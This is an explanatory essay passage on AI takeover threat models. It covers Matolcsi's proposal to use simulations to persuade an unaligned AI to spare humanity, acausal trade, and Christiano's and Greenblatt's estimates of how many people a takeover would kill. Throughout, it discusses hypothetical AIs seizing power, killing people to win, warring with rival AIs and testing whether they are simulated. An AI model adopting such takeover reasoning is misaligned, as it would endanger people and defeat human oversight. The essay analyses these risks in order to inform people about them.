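A buyer could also trade with an AI that never thinks about other branches, by making it doubt which world it is in. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Nick Bostrom later discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture", in which an AI changes its behaviour because it may be living in a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI*, which is partly meant for machines to read, tries to persuade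 a paperclip-maximising AI that preserving humans is in its interest. Christiano's 2023 comment briefly suggests simulating AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict with humans, then offering them resources if they behave kindly.

David Matolcsi turned this into a detailed proposal. If humans succeed at alignment and settle much of the universe, they would run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations need only be good enough to fool a young AI that has just become able to take over. When an AI does take over in a simulation, the humans would give it ten planets in the real universe if it leaves people alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes smart enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that harms people,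 or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before making this change, would get at best a server to run on.

An unaligned AI in the real world would not know it was in the real world. If it puts probability *s* on being in one of these simulations, then by sparing Earth it gains an average of 10*s* planets and loses an average of 1 − *s*. Sparing Earth is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

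Ten planets would be far too little to offer if sparing humans also delayed the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He raises this to as much as one part in a hundred million, in case rival aliens are expanding too. He thinks enough people would contribute to an offer of ten times that share.

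Soares argued in 2022 that an AI would recognise that it was in the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run. Matolcsi answers that this is true of humans today but not of descendants with the resources of whole galaxies. He also admits that the "bamboozling" in his title is a joke. The scheme is essentially acausal trade, in which humans in luckier worlds give up resources to save humans in unluckier ones.

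Christiano lists several reasons trade might fail to protect humans. The AI might not take seriously the idea that it is in a simulation, or it might imagine so many possible simulators with different wishes that it ignored them all. The reward for sparing humans would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover, because an AI that thought bombing a country would help it win would accept a smaller reward.

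Commenters also objected that an AI that had already won could run its own simulations and, with far more resources than humans are likely to have, reassure its younger self that ignoring humans was safe. They added that future humans might not honor the deal, since nobody alive today can bind them. Matolcsi wants to make a promise now because he fears that, once he and his friends are safe, ten planets will seem too much to give in return for one. The AI needs only a fair chance that humans will honor the deal, so this second problem is less serious than it looks.

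### Whether the buyers could deliver

Soares had already raised several doubts about trade between branches, which Matolcsi quotes and tries to answer. One is that humans may succeed in extremely few branches. Giving humanity a 20% chance expresses uncertainty and doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of the branches that start from today. Soares guesses that the outcome is already largely settled, one way or the other. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, it happens in about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ of branches, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for humans in the other branches. With the figures in the illustration above, survivors willing to give up a millionth of their resources could offer enough if success took up to about 11 lucky tosses. If they gave up everything, they could offer enough for up to about 31 tosses.

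Matolcsi replies that the resources need not come only from branches that split off from today onward. They could also come from branches that split off 200 years ago, or from other civilisations much like this one. In a later exchange, Soares accepted the arithmetic for this larger group. If surviving civilisations each spend a millionth of their resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AI demands a thousand times the basic amount in return, each civilisation that fails still gets a trillionth. But he thought the failures might be closely linked, so that nearly all civilisations as badly prepared as this one would fail.

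The survivors would also have to know what to offer. Soares notes that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Having to satisfy different AIs does not by itself increase the total the survivors must give. If 99 different AIs each rule one failed branch, the successful branch gives each of them 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, and the total is the same as before. But the total rises if the survivors guess wrong about what the AIs want, because anything they make that no actual AI wants is wasted. Soares argues that this waste grows exponentially with the amount of information they lack. In the illustration, each missing bit doubles the total, so 20 missing bits would raise it to about 5% of everything the survivors own, and 25 would raise it to more than they own.

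Matolcsi thinks simulations avoid this problem, since a simulated AI can be given what it wants. He and Soares argued at length about whether a real AI should then suspect that it is simulated. Soares said simulators could choose from so many possible AIs that any particular one should think it is much more likely to be real than simulated. Matolcsi replied that the AI knows no more than the simulators do about which AIs real history produces. If half of all civilisations avoid an AI takeover and each of those simulates two takeovers, there are two simulated AIs for every real one, and an AI that knows only this should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is simulated. He conceded that the scheme would have a serious problem if the AI knew much better than the simulators what real worlds look like. Neither convinced the other, and each offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would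 say.

Other buyers might also outbid the ones who want humans alive. This would matter most if both groups wanted the same thing, such as Earth's matter or the humans themselves, because otherwise the AI could often accept both offers.

Even if a trade succeeded, humans might not get what they would have chosen. Soares worries that alien buyers, like a kind AI, would provide a budget of wishes rather than fulfill humanity's extrapolated volition. Matolcsi mostly avoids this problem by asking for much less. He wants the AI to leave people alone on Earth and protect them from further catastrophes, and he expects it could predict that this would earn the reward. He would still give two planets, rather than ten, to an AI that killed everybody but ran them as software.

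Greenblatt, who discussed these schemes with Soares, agreed that kindness is more likely than trade to save humans. His wild guess was that there is a 35% chance this kind of insurance would matter. He had earlier written that it would be "totally insane" to depend on such arguments or to think they made the situation acceptable.

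## How likely death is after a takeover, and what the answer changes

In April 2023 Christiano published his probabilities for several bad outcomes from AI, after seeing people misinterpret numbers he had given on a podcast. One common mistake was to confuse dying with having a bad future. In his list, "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it divides |
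|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AIs that humans build; 7% by smarter AIs that those AIs go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

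Most humans die because of a takeover in 11% of possible futures, and a takeover happens in 22%, so the chance of mass death given a takeover is

11% ÷ 22% = 50%.

The same table implies that most people survive the first ten years in 26 of the 46 percentage points of ruined futures.

A commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only those ten years. If there were another 3% chance of a takeover killing most people later, the chance that a takeover kills most people would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. In reply to a similar question, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

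By "most" he meant more than half of all humans. He warned that the numbers have "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring to him even on that. One commenter made similar guesses but thought the agreement mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are.

Christiano's probabilities take into account people's efforts to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried to prevent one, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. He again gave the AI's slight concern for humans as the main reason they might survive a takeover.

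### What he has said since

Christiano has become much more worried about a takeover happening soon. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of takeover within three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the next year alone, which is nearly half the probability he once gave for a takeover at any time. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports odds near 50% over three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps. This is close to his 2023 figure for a world that made no effort, although the conditions aren't quite the same, so he may have changed his mind more about how soon a takeover could happen than about how likely it is.

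His language about deaths has changed less. He told the Toronto audience it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if Earth became uninhabitable. That is compatible with 50%, but also with 40% or 70%. The subtitle of Wells's article attributes a stronger claim to him, that AI will probably kill most of us.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes Christiano as saying that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. He also said there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year unaligned AI would stop people living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below one half, and the 20% includes outcomes other than death, so neither statement replaces the 2023 estimate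 of how many people a takeover would kill.

### Why he does not go much lower

Slight kindness protects humans only from an AI that gains very little by killing them. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano describes several situations in which an AI could gain a lot by killing humans, or might want something that humans can't survive.

Christiano considers war between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. A delay that hardly matters to AI society as a whole could matter a great deal to an AI with a rival. As an invented example, suppose two equal AIs are dividing the universe and sparing humans would reduce one AI's share from 50% to 49%. That AI would lose 2% of what it could otherwise have had, but with *k* = 10⁻⁶ it would be willing to give up only a millionth.

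The AIs could avoid this loss by agreeing not to race on Earth. One commenter expected AIs with different goals to negotiate a division of the universe, but thought they might forget to include humans. Another pointed out that colonial powers fought each other constantly while conquering everybody else. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the cause of death that worries Christiano most is unlikely. Soares is still more pessimistic than Christiano, because he doubts that the winner would care about humans in a way that helps them.

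A weak AI might also kill a great many people to take over. It might carry out a threat against a country, or have no other reliable way to stop humans from fighting back. If mass killing raised its chance of success by one in ten thousand, that would be worth roughly a ten-thousandth of everything it hoped to own, which is a hundred times what an AI with *k* = 10⁻⁶ would sacrifice for humans. Kindness that would easily protect humans once the AI was secure may therefore fail to protect them while it is still fighting.

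Finally, an AI may want something other than resources in general, such as to turn Earth itself into a giant data centre. It may also be too impatient to delay its expansion, or it may dislike humans. Christiano thinks training gives AIs far less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans, because spite gains an AI nothing during training. A commenter replied that spite might develop if developers trained AIs in competition with one another, or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

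### Greenblatt's estimate, cause by cause

Christiano did not divide his 50% among these causes, but Greenblatt made such a division in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction.

Christiano defines death and extinction more broadly than usual. He also counts a person as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, changes them into someone extremely different or does something to them that they would consider as bad as death. Rewiring everybody's brain to approve of the AI would count. By extinction, he means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover. He doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed choice to stop existing or to become something else.

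He starts with industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from their own preferences or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that the motive won't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get around to acting on it. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

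which he rounds to 70%. He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. An AI that cared this much would probably spare humans even if it were impatient or racing, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to about 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid expansion at all, which helps a little more. He ends with a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. On average it kills about 30% of people.

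An AI might actively want to kill humans, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, but this adds less to the risk of death. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them. Somebody might also have the AI harm humans as a threat against a third party. Greenblatt gives an 8% chance of many deaths from such motives and a 4% chance of extinction. He expects most AIs, on reflection, not to care so specifically about the condition of people now alive.

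The takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. AIs might need to kill to win or to keep power they had only partly secured, and failed attempts by other AIs could also cause deaths. But an AI might avoid killing because it temporarily needed human allies. If industry does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

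The three chances of extinction come to roughly 15% + 4% + 4%, or 23%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of humanity killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

These figures suggest that even if slight kindness prevented every death from industrial expansion, about 30% of people on average would still die in the fighting or because of hostile motives.

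The estimate is also very sensitive to the 85% chance that AIs would have some motive to spare humans. One commenter on the notes accepted the general argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If that figure replaces the 85% and Greenblatt's other figures stay the same, the chance that AIs have a strong enough motive to spare humans drops to around 10%, and industry alone would probably kill most people.

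Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%.

### What would count as survival

MIRI's public position sounds much more certain. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Soares and Yudkowsky, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. But some of the apparent disagreement with Christiano is about which outcomes count as death.

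Soares has said he can't confidently rule out a small future for humans, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer or in a zoo run by aliens. He hasn't tried hard to work out which outcome is most likely, because humanity would lose nearly the whole universe in all of them. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but if it replaced people with an improved imitation, he would say it had killed them. In every future he finds plausible where humanity continues, people first go through something he considers death, such as the destruction of their bodies.

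If an AI sold people's brain scans to aliens who gave them pleasant lives, Soares would still say the AI had killed those people. Greenblatt's answer would depend on whether they would be content with this on reflection. Christiano told Soares that the distinction mattered if the AI would spend only a trillionth of its resources on humans, but that at a billionth, humans wouldn't have to die at all.

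People could also survive in their own bodies but lose the world they live in now. An AI could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or freeze people and revive them later. Christiano notes that even a fairly impatient AI might do something like this, because it would slow the AI's industry less than preserving the present world would. Someone who hears that humans would "survive" probably doesn't picture outcomes like these.

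*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) predicts that humans will probably live well but never regain control if developers stay on their current course and soon build AI that can advance technology without human help. Superintelligent AIs would have little use for human labour, so they would have no reason to mistreat people the way farms mistreat animals for meat. Technology wouldn't be scarce, so the AIs could look after people about as well as the matter and computing power they allotted to humans would allow.

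A trillionth of the reachable universe might be a large share by present standards. The post cites an estimate of about four billion reachable galaxies, and a trillionth of those is 0.004 of a galaxy. If an average galaxy has a hundred billion stars, humans would get 400 million stars. An AI that merely left Earth alone would give them far less. Even with the larger share, no human could grow into a mind comparable to the AIs in charge, and humanity would run out of resources long before it otherwise might have.

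All this requires the AIs to care about humans at least slightly, as humans might care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could easily spare. One commenter called the balance very fragile, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and ones that valued them a little more would share power. In reply to another comment, the post's author conceded that a very stingy AI might not even keep brain scans. It could recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, using AIs that pretended to be humans to raise the first generation. Humanity would have a future, but everyone alive today would be dead, including the families people worry about. This is a reason to be careful with claims that humanity would probably survive.

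### What the number changes

Christiano says the chance of death after a takeover makes little difference to his priorities. He considers a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. He also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover would probably prevent whether or not people survived. Greenblatt agrees that moderate changes in the estimate shouldn't alter what most people do.

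Christiano objects to the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, partly because he thinks it is false and partly because it weakens the argument for caution. He argues that a takeover with a 50% chance of killing billions is already a very good reason to be careful, and that raising the figure to 100% adds little and draws people who warn about AI into disputes where they look unreasonable.

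In a sharper objection to Soares, Shulman said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain. Shulman said that making this claim without believing it, to frighten people who wouldn't worry about the galaxies, would be deceptive, like a climate activist falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. He thought Soares should check the claim especially carefully because it was convenient for Soares's cause.

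Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He thinks the bodies of nearly everyone would be destroyed, and he sees no more need for a caveat here than in advice about seat belts. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, an outcome he considers unlikely. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones. In the other 2023 exchange he went further, saying he was "somewhat persuaded" that leaving out the possibility of stored brains running again later could mislead people, and he considered adding footnotes about it.

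The footnotes would deal with part of Shulman's complaint. People who hear "everyone will die" would usually accept that it covers the destruction of their bodies. But Soares's defence holds only if an AI wouldn't spare people's bodies, and he admitted he hadn't thought about this in great depth. That seems a weak basis for telling the public that death is nearly certain.

Another commenter feared that Christiano's version would make people worry too little. Someone who reads that an unaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise spare people out of kindness, may imagine a small utopia in the other half of cases. A selfish reader might prefer that gamble to holding AI back indefinitely and dying of old age. The commenter thought an AI might just as easily have a slight desire for power over humans, and was not sure that survival would be better than death.

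Christiano replied that he objected to the simpler message because he thought it was wrong. He did not think it was too alarming. He guessed that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. In practice, he expected this difference to matter much less than whether people believed a takeover could happen at all. He also noted that an AI's slight kindness doesn't guarantee a utopia, because its other preferences about humans might be stronger.

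His 2023 figures support his view of how much difference the answer makes. If the chance of mass death after a takeover were 95% instead of 50%, the overall chance of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI would rise from 20% to about 30%. The chance of an irreversibly damaged future would stay at 46%. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death for the benefits of AI might well accept 30% too.

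The difference grows as a takeover becomes more likely. Christiano now suggests the probability of a takeover could be 50% within three years without proactive steps. At that probability, the same change would raise the chance of mass death from takeover from 25% to about 48%. For someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks a takeover is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, it would reduce the chance of surviving superintelligence from about even to almost none.
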